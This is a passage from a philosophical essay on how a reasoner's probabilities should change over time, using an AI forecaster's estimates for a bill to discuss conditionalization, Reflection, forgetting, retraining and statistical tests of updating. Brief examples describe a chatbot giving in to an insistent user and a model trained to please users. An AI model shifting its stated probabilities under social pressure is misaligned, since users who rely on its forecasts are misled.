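In 2010, Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed a different argument, which needs no plan. On Thursday, the system disregards the cases that the evidence has ruled out and scores each possible answer using Monday's weights for the remaining cases. After an approval, those weights are 24% for the bill becoming law and 16% for its failing. The score for stating a probability of q is therefore 0.24(1 − q)² + 0.16q², which is lowest at q = 0.6.

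Dmitri Gallow raised two objections. First, the weights no longer add up to 1, so the usual reasons for maximizing expected value do not apply. Second, a person who cares only about accuracy has no obvious reason to disregard cases because the evidence excludes them, since that is a rule about evidence. He instead changed the measure of accuracy so that all credences get the same neutral score in the excluded cases, and this also leads to 60%.

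In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Pettigrew says he first accepted these objections and later changed his mind. He answers the first by deriving the calculation from simpler conditions on preferences. One is that a person should prefer an option that is better in every case the evidence allows. Another concerns two options that differ only in two equally probable cases, both of which the evidence allows. If one option is better in the first case by as much as it is worse in the second, the person should be indifferent between them. He answers the second objection by saying that a person who cares about accuracy cares about how accurate they actually are, and the evidence shows that the cases it excludes are not actual.

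This seems a good reason for the system to ignore the excluded cases on Thursday, but not a reason to weight the remaining cases 24 to 16. If the system has since come to think that an approved bill is as likely to fail as to pass, it will weight them equally, and the same calculation will give 50%. The argument therefore supports 60% only if Monday's weights still have authority on Thursday.

### The case against that authority

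Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, argues that past opinions have no authority merely because they are one's own. He begins with the main reason for thinking they do, which is that a belief can preserve what someone learned after they forget the evidence. He believes that India has more people than the United States but no longer remembers how he learned it. If he ignored the belief for that reason, he would lose what he had learned. Conditional probabilities often preserve the lessons of experience in the same way.

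However, this shows only that learning is worth preserving, and other people have learned things too. Christensen imagines meeting an expert on fish at a party while carrying a "belief-downloader". The device finds some claim about fish on which they disagree and replaces his belief with hers. He does not know which belief it will replace, so he has no particular reason to doubt any of them. Using the device is rational if she knows more than he does and irrational if she knows less. If they are equally well informed, Christensen thinks it makes no difference whether he uses it. But if consistency with one's own past had any value of its own, he should leave the device off in that case.

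However, he might remember having recently believed the opposite, and this memory would be evidence against the new belief. Christensen grants that he cannot entirely remove this problem from the example, but he thinks the intuition about the fish beliefs survives it. He concludes that people should not give their opinions special status in deciding what to believe just because those opinions are their own. Their opinions usually have a large influence anyway, since people have good reason to think their beliefs are reliable and often do not know what anyone else thinks.

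On this view, the 60% the system stated on Monday is evidence on Thursday, and its weight depends on how reliable the system was on Monday. If an equally reliable forecaster had given 50% on the same supposition, the system would have no reason to prefer its own number.

The philosopher Richard Foley objects that a person cannot be neutral between their present and future opinions, because the present self has to do the judging. Christensen replies that if we trust our future opinions because we trust our own faculties, our present and future selves seem to be on a par. But even if Foley is right, his argument does not support binding the system on Thursday to the probabilities it stated on Monday, because the self doing the judging on Thursday is the Thursday one.

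Time-slice views go further. Hedden holds that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and that we should treat beliefs about our own attitudes at other times like beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view. On these views, if Thursday's evidence supports 50%, then 50% is the right answer on Thursday, and differing from Monday's answer is not an additional fault.

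The accuracy-dominance argument also faces a version of Christensen's objection about two people who disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives a claim 40% and another gives it 60%. Their Brier scores add up to 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. If both said 50%, the total would improve to 0.50 either way. Adding up accuracy therefore favors agreement between two strangers just as it favors agreement between one person's earlier and later probabilities.

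In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern respond that the pressure is real in both cases, but only for people or times that share an aim and can coordinate. Three researchers down the hall from each other who are working out the structure of the same molecule should try to reconcile their opinions. Two rival fossil hunters who do not care about each other's accuracy have no such reason to reconcile theirs. Two mathematicians are also not irrational for failing to combine their insights if the Cold War prevents them from communicating. One person's earlier and later selves normally share aims and are connected by memory, but not always, so Easwaran and Stern conclude that conditionalization is not a universal requirement.

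### When both sides give the same answer

Time-slice theorists and defenders of conditionalization often agree about what the system should say. Suppose that each body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, and that a single probability function describes this support for all bodies of evidence. If the system responds correctly on Monday, it has the credences that Monday's evidence supports. If it keeps all of that evidence and learns only of the approval, its evidence on Thursday supports Monday's credences conditional on approval. Both sides will then recommend 60% and disagree only about why.

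Following the evidence and sticking to Monday's credences can lead to different answers if those credences were wrong. Suppose the history of similar bills was available on Monday and supported a 45% chance of passage after an approval, but the system misread it and said 60%. A rule that binds Thursday's answer to Monday's would require the system to say 60% again. A time-slice theorist would say the right answer is 45%. Someone who thinks only the combination of Monday's and Thursday's answers matters can also accept 45%, provided the system withdraws Monday's number.

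If the evidence permits more than one answer, two opinions can also each be rational but together violate Pettigrew's principle. He gives the example of a person who favours the more extreme of two reasonable opinions in the evening, after a stressful day, and knows that after a night's sleep they will favour the milder one. Pettigrew is unsure whether the person has done anything wrong, and he leaves it to the reader to decide whether the case defeats the principle and the arguments that rest on it.

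The agreement also depends on the system keeping its old evidence. A person can forget, and a language model in a new session may lack documents it was given in an earlier one. The system then cannot work out what its full evidence would support, and an old forecast may be the best remaining record of that evidence.

### Stating a probability as a commitment

Van Fraassen explains the authority of opinions over time in a completely different way. His view, known as voluntarism, is that stating a probability is a commitment, and he compares opinions with intentions. If someone answers a marriage proposal by saying that they fully intend to marry the proposer, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage, the facts may all be correct, but the reply is badly wrong because it treats a decision as something to predict.

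Van Fraassen makes a similar point about belief with a deliberately silly example. A scientist who rejects materialism, the view that everything is physical, helps to discover that a dietary deficiency causes people to accept it, then learns that they will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks that the scientist, if asked whether they now expect to become a materialist, should say that, being forewarned, they will take care to change their mind only for good reasons. They may be able to do this. People who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains learn to discount some of the pain as the condition gets worse, and the scientist could likewise notice a growing sympathy for materialism without treating it as a considered opinion. If the deficiency destroyed even that ability, van Fraassen would no longer count the results as the scientist's opinions.

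He therefore sees a violation of Reflection as a failure of integrity. It resembles saying "it will rain, and I do not believe that it will", which could be true but which nobody can coherently believe of themselves. He does not claim that integrity must always come first. He thinks it is normal, and usually forgivable, for people to be irrational sometimes.

The commitment is to revise one's opinions in ways one can now endorse. It doesn't require repeating a number, or even conditionalizing, since van Fraassen denies that conditionalization is the only rational way to change one's mind. A system that says 50% after an approval keeps the commitment if it does so because it found a mistake in Monday's reasoning, but breaks it if it does so because someone phrased the question gloomily.

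In *Reflections on reflection*, Green and Hitchcock set aside whether the betting arguments work. They argue that Reflection, properly interpreted, is less counterintuitive than it appears, and that the counterexamples from Christensen and others are not decisive. But this does not help voluntarism, since they think the descriptive view suits Reflection better.

There is some reason to share their doubt. A borrower can sincerely promise to repay a loan and still see a one-in-five chance of failing to. The promise creates an obligation to repay without settling whether the borrower should expect to. In the same way, a commitment to revise one's opinions well does not by itself justify confidence that one will. That confidence has to come from evidence about one's own record, which someone who treats stated probabilities as descriptions would already consult.

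### Separate sessions and the people who rely on them

Suppose a user asks about the bill on Monday and again on Thursday, in sessions that don't share memory. On the impartial view, the model does nothing wrong if its Thursday answer differs from Monday's, which it could not see. If the user pastes in Monday's forecast, the model should treat it as evidence, but only weak evidence if it already has all the information behind that forecast. Two runs of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters.

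Voluntarism requires someone who can keep the commitment. A session without access to Monday's answer can neither honour nor withdraw it. The company that operates the system can do both, because it can store forecasts and supply them to later sessions. If the company presents the system to customers as a single forecaster, it makes sense to hold the company to the commitment.

Easwaran and Stern's two conditions lead to a similar conclusion. In their example, a couple is shopping for one dinner. One partner expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while the other expects rain and buys a roast. Similarly, two employees of one firm might ask about the bill in separate sessions and get 30% and 60%. One then cancels the preparations for the new law while the other hires staff for it. Because the employees share an aim, a common record of forecasts would let them coordinate.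 Two unrelated users who get different numbers have no shared project that the difference could damage, though at least one of them has a less accurate forecast than the system could have given.

Users who relied on Monday's 30% have no right to expect the same number later. They want a forecast because they want to know about the bill, and after an approval, repeating the old number would misinform them. Under Monday's conditional probabilities, a system that kept saying 30% after the approval to avoid upsetting anyone's plans would have an expected Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.24 if it said 60%.

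The case for notifying users of changes is stronger. Van Fraassen points out that a listener deciding whether to carry an umbrella would rather wait for the morning forecast, but will use the evening one if the decision cannot wait, because it is normally the best available estimate of the morning forecast. Listeners know when the next forecast is due, but a chatbot user usually finds out that a number has changed only by asking again, and may still be acting on the old one. An operator that sells forecasts for particular decisions should therefore tell its customers about changes that could affect those decisions. A firm that prepares for the law only above 55% should clearly be told of a move from 30% to 60%, but probably need not be told of a move to 35%. For a casual question in a free chat, a date on the forecast may be enough.

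Users also need the reason for a change, because it determines what they should do with the old number. If the forecasts are 30% and 45%, nothing has happened in between, and the user cannot tell which session reasoned better, the user should treat them like the opinions of two equally good forecasters. Averaging them to 37.5% gives a Brier score 0.0056 lower than the average of the two separate scores, whether or not the bill becomes law. But if the forecast rose from 30% to 60% because the committee approved the bill, averaging would give 45% and make the expected score 0.0225 worse than at 60%. And if the system had misread the bill on Monday, the user should discard Monday's forecast.

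An operator can make such reasons easier to check by storing each forecast with the evidence the system had at the time. If a new model version causes the change, the operator often cannot identify what in the training led to it, but can still tell users that the model has changed and run the new version on Monday's evidence. If the new version also gives 30%, the later news probably explains most of the change. If it gives 50%, much of the change comes from the model, and users should ask which version has the better record on similar bills.

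## Cases in which a rational reasoner departs from its earlier probabilities

Conditionalization and Reflection are both open to doubt when something other than learning changes a credence. Most of the counterexamples philosophers have offered are to Reflection, and Briggs sorts these into six types. Two other cases cause more trouble for conditionalization, one where the reasoner meets a hypothesis it had never considered and one where it thinks longer about evidence it already has. All of these cases have counterparts in AI systems.

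| What changes the credence | Example in an AI system | Principle in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired judgment | An insistent user wears the system down | Reflection |
| Misleading evidence | The system believes a fabricated press release | Reflection |
| Forgetting | A document drops out of the context window | Reflection, stability and conditionalization |
| A new hypothesis | A user mentions a procedure the system had overlooked | Conditionalization |
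| Longer thought | The system gets ten minutes instead of one second | Stability and conditionalization |
| New standards | A retrained version replaces the old one | Reflection, unless the change is an improvement |

### Impaired judgment and misleading evidence

Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to convince him that steering towards their rocks leads to peace and happiness. If he is sure he will hear it, Reflection requires him to believe this already. Christensen's 1991 version uses an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone is sure this afternoon that they will take LSQ tonight, Reflection requires them to be 99% confident already, although taking the drug is no evidence that they can fly.

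Neither story is a counterexample to conditionalization, because Ulysses and the drug-taker learn nothing that supports their later beliefs and so violate the rule by adopting them. Briggs points out an exception, a drug that plants false evidence, such as the belief that God has come down from the clouds and announced that the taker can fly. Someone who conditionalizes on that belief follows the rule and still ends up 99% confident of being able to fly.

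A chatbot that gives in to pressure is in much the same position as Ulysses. Suppose its developer has told it that when a user insists ten times that a bill is doomed, it usually ends up giving the bill a 5% chance of passing. That is no reason to say 5% at the start of the conversation.

Patrick Maher's example of a magician called Persi is harder, because what Persi says is some evidence of how the coin landed. Someone is 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but Persi is so eloquent that he will convince them completely even if he is only guessing. Reflection requires them to be certain of heads on the supposition that they will later be certain of heads. Briggs argues for a better answer, which is that their credence on that supposition should be 95%. If Persi convinces them of heads, there is a 90% chance that he knew, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance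 that he guessed wrongly.

Briggs generalizes this in a formula called Distorted Reflection:

P(A | p<sub>t</sub>(A) = x) = x − d<sub>x</sub>

Here d<sub>x</sub> is the amount by which the reasoner expects a later credence of x to exceed what true evidence would support. For Persi it is five percentage points. For LSQ it is the difference between 99% and the present credence, so learning that one will take the drug leaves the present credence unchanged.

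The same correction applies to the bill. Suppose the system will move to 60% whenever it reads a press release announcing the committee's approval, but believes that one in ten such releases is fabricated after a rejection. Its current credence, conditional on a release moving it to 60%, should be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. The system can work this out in advance, so it can plan to say 55% when it reads the release. Ulysses cannot rely on such a plan, because the song will affect the faculty he would use to carry it out.

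Not every expected change of mind is a counterexample. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that she should already be doubtful, before the contrary evidence arrives, if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to respond to it properly. Similarly, if a system knows that its first forecasts for bills usually fall once it has read more, and it thinks the later forecasts are better, it should lower the first one.

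### Forgetting

In William Talbott's example, as Briggs presents it, someone is eating spaghetti for dinner. They expect to forget the meal eventually but to remember that they have spaghetti about 10% of the time, so they know that their credence in having eaten it tonight will fall to 10%. Reflection would require them to give it 10% now, while they are eating it. The later 10% is also a problem for conditionalization, which would keep them nearly certain because they will have learned nothing that counts against spaghetti.

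Van Fraassen replies with a version about a breakfast croissant. He thinks that a year later he should have a definite opinion about how often he was eating croissants at the time, but no opinion about whether he ate one on any particular day. A completely vague opinion is consistent with any earlier credence, so it satisfies his range version of Reflection. But how often he ate croissants would be a good basis for setting odds on a bet about that day's breakfast, and a forecaster who has to state a number needs to use it.

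Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) accepts that forgetting violates Reflection and treats it as a defect in how someone forms beliefs, but one that can be worth accepting because remembering everything has drawbacks. The same applies to AI systems, because a longer context costs more to process and an operator may reasonably let old documents drop out. Suppose that on Monday the system has a memo in which the committee's chair promises to support the bill. The memo raises the probability of committee approval to 70%, which raises the bill's probability of passing to 45%. On Thursday, a session without the memo gives 30%. Each answer is reasonable given what the session had, and Monday's session should not lower its answer just because it expects Thursday's to lack the memo. Any fault lies in the decision to drop the memo.

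In Frank Arntzenius's story of Shangri-La, a traveller can lose certainty without forgetting anything. A fair coin decides whether the traveller goes by the mountains or by the sea. A traveller who goes by the sea will have those memories replaced on arrival with false memories of the mountains. One who goes by the mountains keeps genuine memories, but on arrival can no longer tell whether they are genuine. While in the mountains, the traveller is certain of having taken that route, but knows that this credence will fall to 50% on arrival. Conditionalization cannot produce that fall, because it never lowers a credence of 100%.

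*I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* uses the story to ask whether belief should fit only one's present evidence or also one's earlier evidence. Time-slice views support the first answer, and the Brier score can support either, depending on when one calculates it. Before the toss, the traveller knows that the memories on arrival will be the same whichever way the coin lands, so any plan that relies on them has to give the same answer in both cases. Saying 50% guarantees a score of 0.25, while being certain of the mountains scores 0 after heads and 1 after tails, an average of 0.5. But on the mountain path the traveller already knows that the coin landed heads, so certainty has the better expected score.

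An AI system that keeps notes between sessions can be in the traveller's position. Suppose it finds a note in its own style saying that it has read the committee's minutes and that the bill was approved. It also knows that other programs can write to the same file. Even if the note is genuine, the system should be less confident than it was when it had the minutes. Unlike the traveller, it can fetch the minutes again.

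### What the repairs leave of Reflection

Briggs keeps the principle but restricts it. Under Qualified Reflection, a reasoner must match its later credence only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on whatever it learns and that whatever it takes itself to have learned will be true. Briggs also assumes that the reasoner knows its present credences, that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will arrive, and that the reasoner can be sure conditionalization is the right way to update. The principle then follows from the laws of probability. For the bill, only an approval would take the system to 60%, so supposing that its later credence will be 60% is the same as supposing an approval, and the system already gives the bill 60% given an approval. If several pieces of evidence would each lead to 60%, the bill has a 60% probability given each of them, and so also given that one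 of them will arrive.

The restriction rules out the counterexamples, because someone who expects to take LSQ, forget a meal or fall for Persi's eloquence is not certain of conditionalizing on true evidence. Richard Jeffrey similarly proposed limiting Reflection to changes that the reasoner regards as reasonable. Van Fraassen prefers to leave the principle as it is and not count some later states as opinions at all, such as talking in one's sleep or repeating what a torturer dictates. He admits that some cases fall in between, such as a diner who has drunk a lot and speaks confidently of being able to drive home. Both approaches require someone to judge whether the later state deserves trust before applying the principle.

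This makes the principle look empty, as if it required people to trust their later credences only when those credences are trustworthy. Distorted Reflection adds to this suspicion because it follows from the definition of d<sub>x</sub>, so reasoners can satisfy it whatever they think about their later credences.

The restricted principle still rules out some combinations. The system described earlier gives the bill 30%, expects to say 42% on average later, and conditionalizes. If it also claims that it will respond correctly to true evidence, it contradicts itself. To resolve this, it can change the 30%, change the way it expects to respond, or admit that it expects to make a mistake. Huttegger understands Reflection as this kind of diagnosis. Someone who violates it cannot regard their own way of changing their mind as rational, but the diagnosis does not determine what they should do about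 it. It does not require Ulysses to believe today what the Sirens will make him believe tomorrow.

Huttegger also derives Reflection from accuracy, without assuming that the later credence comes from conditionalizing. The proof compares the credence a reasoner expects to have with other credences it could calculate from that one alone. If the system expects to be at 90% in cases where it now thinks 60% is right, it can plan to say 60% instead. This requires no extra information about the bill and improves its expected Brier score in those cases from 0.33 to 0.24. A reasoner that has already made every such correction satisfies Reflection.

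Satisfying Reflection is much weaker evidence of good judgment than violating it is of bad judgment. Green and Hitchcock imagine Rational Joe, who thinks he is as likely to overestimate the weight of his evidence as to underestimate it. His expected errors cancel, so he satisfies Reflection. Briggs notes that someone could satisfy Reflection in this way even if they were certain they would make severe mistakes, as long as they had no idea in which direction. An AI system would also satisfy it if it could predict that its probabilities will be erratic but not whether they will tend to be too high or too low.

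### A hypothesis nobody had considered

Conditionalization starts from a conditional probability the reasoner already has, so it cannot deal with a possibility the reasoner has never thought of. Suppose a user mentions on Tuesday that the bill's sponsors could attach its text to the annual budget, which does not go through the committee. The system had not considered this on Monday, so it had no probability for it or for anything else conditional on it. This kind of change is called awareness growth in the literature.

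The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013, known as reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence (2019)* states the rule, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old events must stay the same:

P<sub>new</sub>(E) / P<sub>new</sub>(F) = P<sub>old</sub>(E) / P<sub>old</sub>(F)

A new possibility therefore takes its share from the old ones in proportion to their size. If the system gives the budget route 20%, Monday's four possibilities shrink as follows:

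| Possibility | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and becomes law | 24% | 19.2% |
| Approved and fails | 16% | 12.8% |
| Not approved and becomes law, by a route already considered | 6% | 4.8% |
| Not approved and fails | 54% | 43.2% |
| Becomes law through the budget | not considered | 20% |

The bill still has a 60% probability of becoming law after an approval, because the ratio of 19.2 to 12.8 is the same as that of 24 to 16. But its overall probability rises from 30% to 44%, although nothing has happened in the legislature. The rule doesn't determine the 20%, which the system has to estimate from scratch.

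Taken literally, the four possibilities the table lists for Monday covered everything that could happen, and the budget route was one way for the bill to become law without approval. The system gave that outcome 6% on Monday. Reverse Bayesianism then allows the system to divide the 6% between the old routes and the new one, but not to increase it, so the bill's probability stays at 30%. That seems wrong, since the 6% was low only because the system had overlooked a route. The rule gives a sensible result on one description of Monday's opinion and a bad one on the other, and the ratios alone do not determine which description to use.

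The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raise another objection, that a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of two old ones. For example, the budget route might suggest that the sponsors are more determined than the system had supposed, and then 60% after an approval would be too low. *Unforeseen Evidence* can describe such a change in two steps. The reasoner extends its old probabilities to the larger set of possibilities, then conditions on what it has learned. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the second step changes nothing. But the system cannot form the probabilities it needs for the second step until it is aware of the new possibility, so Monday's numbers do not determine the result.

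In 1990, Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos rejected conditionalization as a general requirement of rationality. A simple case shows why someone might. A reasoner is certain that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent, and then sees it land heads twenty times in a row. The reasoner's own probabilities gave this a chance of about one in a million. Yet conditionalizing leaves the probability of heads on the next toss at 50%, however long the run continues. A sensible person would eventually begin to doubt that the coin is fair.

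A defender of conditionalization can reply that the reasoner should not have been certain in the first place. If it had given a probability of one in a thousand to a coin that always lands heads, the twenty tosses would have raised this to 99.9%. The reply works for hypotheses that the reasoner can describe, but less well for a general reserve of probability for "something I have not thought of". Such a reserve does not imply any particular probability for twenty heads, so the reasoner cannot calculate how much the tosses support it.

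A reserve is still useful for checking forecasts. Suppose the operator had asked on Monday for the probability that the bill becomes law by a route not on the list, and the system had given 2%. Giving the budget route 20% on Tuesday would then show that the system had badly underestimated the probability of the unlisted routes. One such case would prove little, since people overlook things. If it kept happening, the operator would have reason to increase the reserve.

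### Thinking longer about the same evidence

A rational reasoner can also change its probability by thinking longer, without new evidence or a new hypothesis. Suppose Monday's prompt contained a public statement by every legislator, and the system answered 30% within a second, without counting how many supported the bill. On Thursday it gets ten minutes, counts a majority in favour, and says 70%.

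Stability rules out this change because the evidence is the same. Conditionalization does not justify it either. The result of the count follows from the statements by arithmetic, and the laws of probability require a probability of 100% for every truth of logic and arithmetic. A reasoner who obeyed those laws would already have been certain of the result on Monday, so conditionalizing on it would change nothing.

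*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about facts that thought alone cannot settle, such as how an unseen coin landed, from uncertainty about facts that it can, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody meets that standard without doing the calculation, so theorists need a different standard for reasoners with limited time.

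Reflection handles this case better than conditionalization. Huttegger applies it to what Skyrms calls "black-box" learning, in which a reasoner changes its opinion in response to an input it cannot describe in advance. Huttegger's examples include merely thinking about a topic. A system whose quick answer is 30% might think, before counting, that there is a one-in-three chance the count will take it to 70% and a two-in-three chance it will take it to 10%. The average of these is 30%, so the quick answer satisfies reflection. But Huttegger's proof assumes that the reasoner's present credences obey the laws of probability, and a system that hasn't done the arithmetic cannot fully meet that condition.

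Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the betting standard instead. They treat a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical claims as prices at which anyone can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true. Each day a slow process proves more theorems, and the reasoner revises its prices. A requirement that nobody can ever profit could not be met, because anyone who has finished a calculation can make money from a reasoner who has not. The requirement therefore covers only trading strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means reasonably quickly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that it also forbids only unlimited profits by a trader with a limited tolerance for risk. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets the requirement a "logical inductor", and they constructed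 an algorithm that does.

Several guarantees still hold in this weaker setting. A logical inductor's probabilities become fully coherent in the limit of infinitely many days. Long before it can calculate a distant digit of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7. It also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. The theorem titled "No Expected Net Update" is the counterpart of the martingale property. Roughly, the gap between today's probability and the probability the reasoner expects to have later shrinks towards zero as the days pass.

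These guarantees hold only in the long run, not for a particular question on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds on how quickly the results begin to hold are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. A logical inductor can lose money and revise its probabilities in predictable ways for a very long time before it improves. The theorems also do not apply to language models, which were not built to satisfy the criterion.

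The restriction to quick strategies still helps when judging a system with a limited reasoning budget. If the system could have predicted its move from 30% to 70% only by counting the statements, its quick answer was not a mistake, because it did not have time to count. But suppose that longer reasoning raises the system's answers about bills by ten points on average. Anyone could then make money with the simple rule of buying after every quick answer and selling after every slow one. The system could have added the ten points to its quick answers itself, and it should do so if the longer reasoning is more accurate.

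### When an older version should defer to a newer one

When retraining changes how a model weighs evidence, the situation resembles Briggs's counterexample to Reflection. An agnostic is deciding whether to take a doctorate at the fictional William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and thinks it 90% likely that studying there would make them a theist. Whether this prediction should affect their current belief depends on what they think of the education. They might expect it to ruin their standards, to make them notice evidence they had been missing, or to make them notice such evidence but slightly overrate it. They should defer completely to their future self only if they think the education would be wholly beneficial.

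Retraining can make a model better or worse at forecasting. A model trained to please its users may have become worse, and one trained on thousands of past bills has probably become better. An older version defers to a newer one if, supposing that the newer version gives a bill some probability of passing, the older version gives it the same probability. Philosophers call this treating the later opinion as an expert. Spohn (2023) finds such deference plausible when the later opinion is better informed, but notes that it may not be, because people forget things, get tired and acquire prejudices. Briggs cites Adam Elga's condition that one should trust both the memory and the judgment of one's later self. With software, an operator can test the two separately.

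Testing for memory means checking what evidence each version had. If the newer version gives 50% without having seen a letter in which the president threatens a veto, the older version should not defer to it. The operator can show the newer version the letter and ask again, and the older version can then consider deferring to the new answer.

A higher version number is not much of a reason for the older version to defer to the newer one on a particular subject, so deciding whether it should requires a track record. The operator could run both versions, with the same documents, on several hundred bills decided after both had finished training. Suppose the older version gave about 30% and the newer about 50% to each bill in some group, and 45% of the group became law. For the next bill of this kind, the older version should adopt 45%, which is the newer version's answer minus a five-point correction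 of the sort that Distorted Reflection describes. If only 30% of the group had become law, the older version should keep its own answer, even if the newer version had the better Brier score across all subjects.

Before the newer version exists, the older one can defer only to what it expects its successor to say. If it has good reason to think that a better-informed successor would give bills like this 40% on average, it should say 40% now. Usually it will have no idea what the successor would say, so the prospect of one gives it no reason to change its answer. The newer version is not obliged in turn to keep the older one's probabilities, and should treat them only as evidence, like any other forecast.

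## Statistical tests of how probabilities move

An operator often has only a log of a system's forecasts, such as 30% on Monday and 60% on Thursday for one bill, and similar pairs for several hundred others. The log doesn't include the evidence behind each forecast or the conditional probabilities the system held at the time. Three tests use the martingale property, under which the expected change in a probability is zero. Two of them need only such a log, while the third needs access to the system.

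### The slope of the changes

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues measures whether the starting probability predicts the change. It fits a straight line to many questions at once:

Δb = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> b<sub>prior</sub> + ε

As before, b<sub>prior</sub> is the earlier probability and Δb is the change in it. The residual ε is the part of Δb that the line doesn't explain. The score M is the fitted slope β<sub>1</sub>, which equals the covariance of Δb and b<sub>prior</sub> divided by the variance of b<sub>prior</sub>.

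Suppose a system gives four bills probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then revises them to 14%, 38%, 62% and 86% after further reasoning. The changes are −6, −2, +2 and +6 points. The starting probabilities differ from their average of 50% by −30, −10, +10 and +30 points. The products of each change and the matching difference add up to 400, and the squared differences add up to 2,000. M is therefore 400/2,000 = 0.2, which means that a starting probability ten points higher goes with a change two points higher. He and colleagues call this entrenchment, because the low forecasts fell and the high ones rose. If the changes had the opposite signs, M would be −0.2, which *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* classes as overreaction.

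The martingale property implies a slope of zero. If the expected change is zero at every starting probability, then the average change and the average of the change times the starting probability are both zero, so the covariance between the change and the starting probability is zero. He and his colleagues considered two alternatives to the slope. The first, a measure of how well the line fits, would also depend on how much beliefs move for unrelated reasons. The second, predicting only the direction of each change, ignored its size and produced results that looked random.

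A slope of zero does not show that the changes were unpredictable. If all four bills had fallen by ten points, anyone could have predicted the changes, but the slope would still be zero. A positive slope can also mislead. Suppose the starting probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and they rise by 1, 3, 5 and 7 points. The slope is again 0.2, yet every forecast has moved towards 50%, against the system's existing view. This is not entrenchment as He and colleagues define it, which is updating in favour of one's existing leanings. The score needs to be read together with the intercept β<sub>0</sub> and the range of starting probabilities.

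He et al. get the probabilities by asking the judge model that scores the reasoning for its own assessment as an independent observer. The score may therefore partly measure how the reasoning persuades the judge.

### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) start from the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind should also be learning a lot. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian whose starting probability is correct, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

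On Monday the system gave the bill 30%, so its uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Committee's decision | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves, bill goes to 60% | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Rejects, bill goes to 10% | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Expected value | | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

An approval makes the system less certain, so the two quantities can differ widely in a single case. They match only on average. The reason is a piece of algebra. If p is the earlier probability and p′ the later one, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is always

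(2p − 1)(p − p′)

The first factor is fixed before the news arrives, and the martingale property makes the expected value of the second factor zero.

Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when probabilities tend to drift towards 50%, and is smaller than that fall when they tend to drift away from it. At a starting probability of 50%, the formula's first factor is zero, so a system that raised every 50% forecast to 75% would pass. Augenblick and Rabin's test and the Martingale Score both multiply each change by the starting probability's distance from a reference point, which is 50% in the former and the sample's average starting probability in the latter. The two can therefore give opposite diagnoses. For the four bills whose probabilities started between 10% and 40% and rose, the Martingale Score indicates entrenchment, while movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by an average of 0.015,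 which suggests overreaction.

Following each forecast until the outcome is known makes the test stronger. Uncertainty is then zero at the end, so expected total movement must equal the starting uncertainty, which is 0.21 for the bill. Suppose a system overreacts by moving to 75% after an approval and 0% after a rejection. On Thursday, movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.135, so the test doesn't detect the overreaction. But if 60% of approved bills and 10% of rejected ones become law, total movement by the end of the year averages 0.30 instead of 0.21.

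Even when it includes outcomes, the test does not detect ignored evidence. If 30% of such bills become law, a system that repeats 30% whatever the committee decides has an expected total movement of 0.21, so it passes. Augenblick and Rabin see some advantage in this, since a reasoner may not have received a piece of news. But the system in the original example had received the news and still repeated 30%.

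A single forecast history is rarely strong evidence that a forecaster isn't Bayesian. The test measures total movement by adding up the squares of the changes in probability. Starting from 50%, a Bayesian has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, which would take 52 swings of 20 points each. No amount of movement is too small to be rational. If a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe, his probability of winning may rise from 50% to certainty in tiny daily steps whose squares add up to almost nothing. The test uses squares because the plain sum of the distances has no upper limit for a Bayesian whose probability moves in many small steps.

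For larger samples, Augenblick and Rabin average the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty, and test whether that average is further from zero than chance would explain. Their rule of thumb is that the data should contain total movement of at least 3, or about fifty updates like Thursday's. They also report the ratio of average movement to the average fall in uncertainty. In a dataset of more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, the ratio was about 1.2, meaning 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The probabilities from an algorithm for predicting baseball games moved slightly too little. In a large sports betting market, the movement in prices was close to the fall in uncertainty after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

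To connect the ratio with particular biases, they write updating in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

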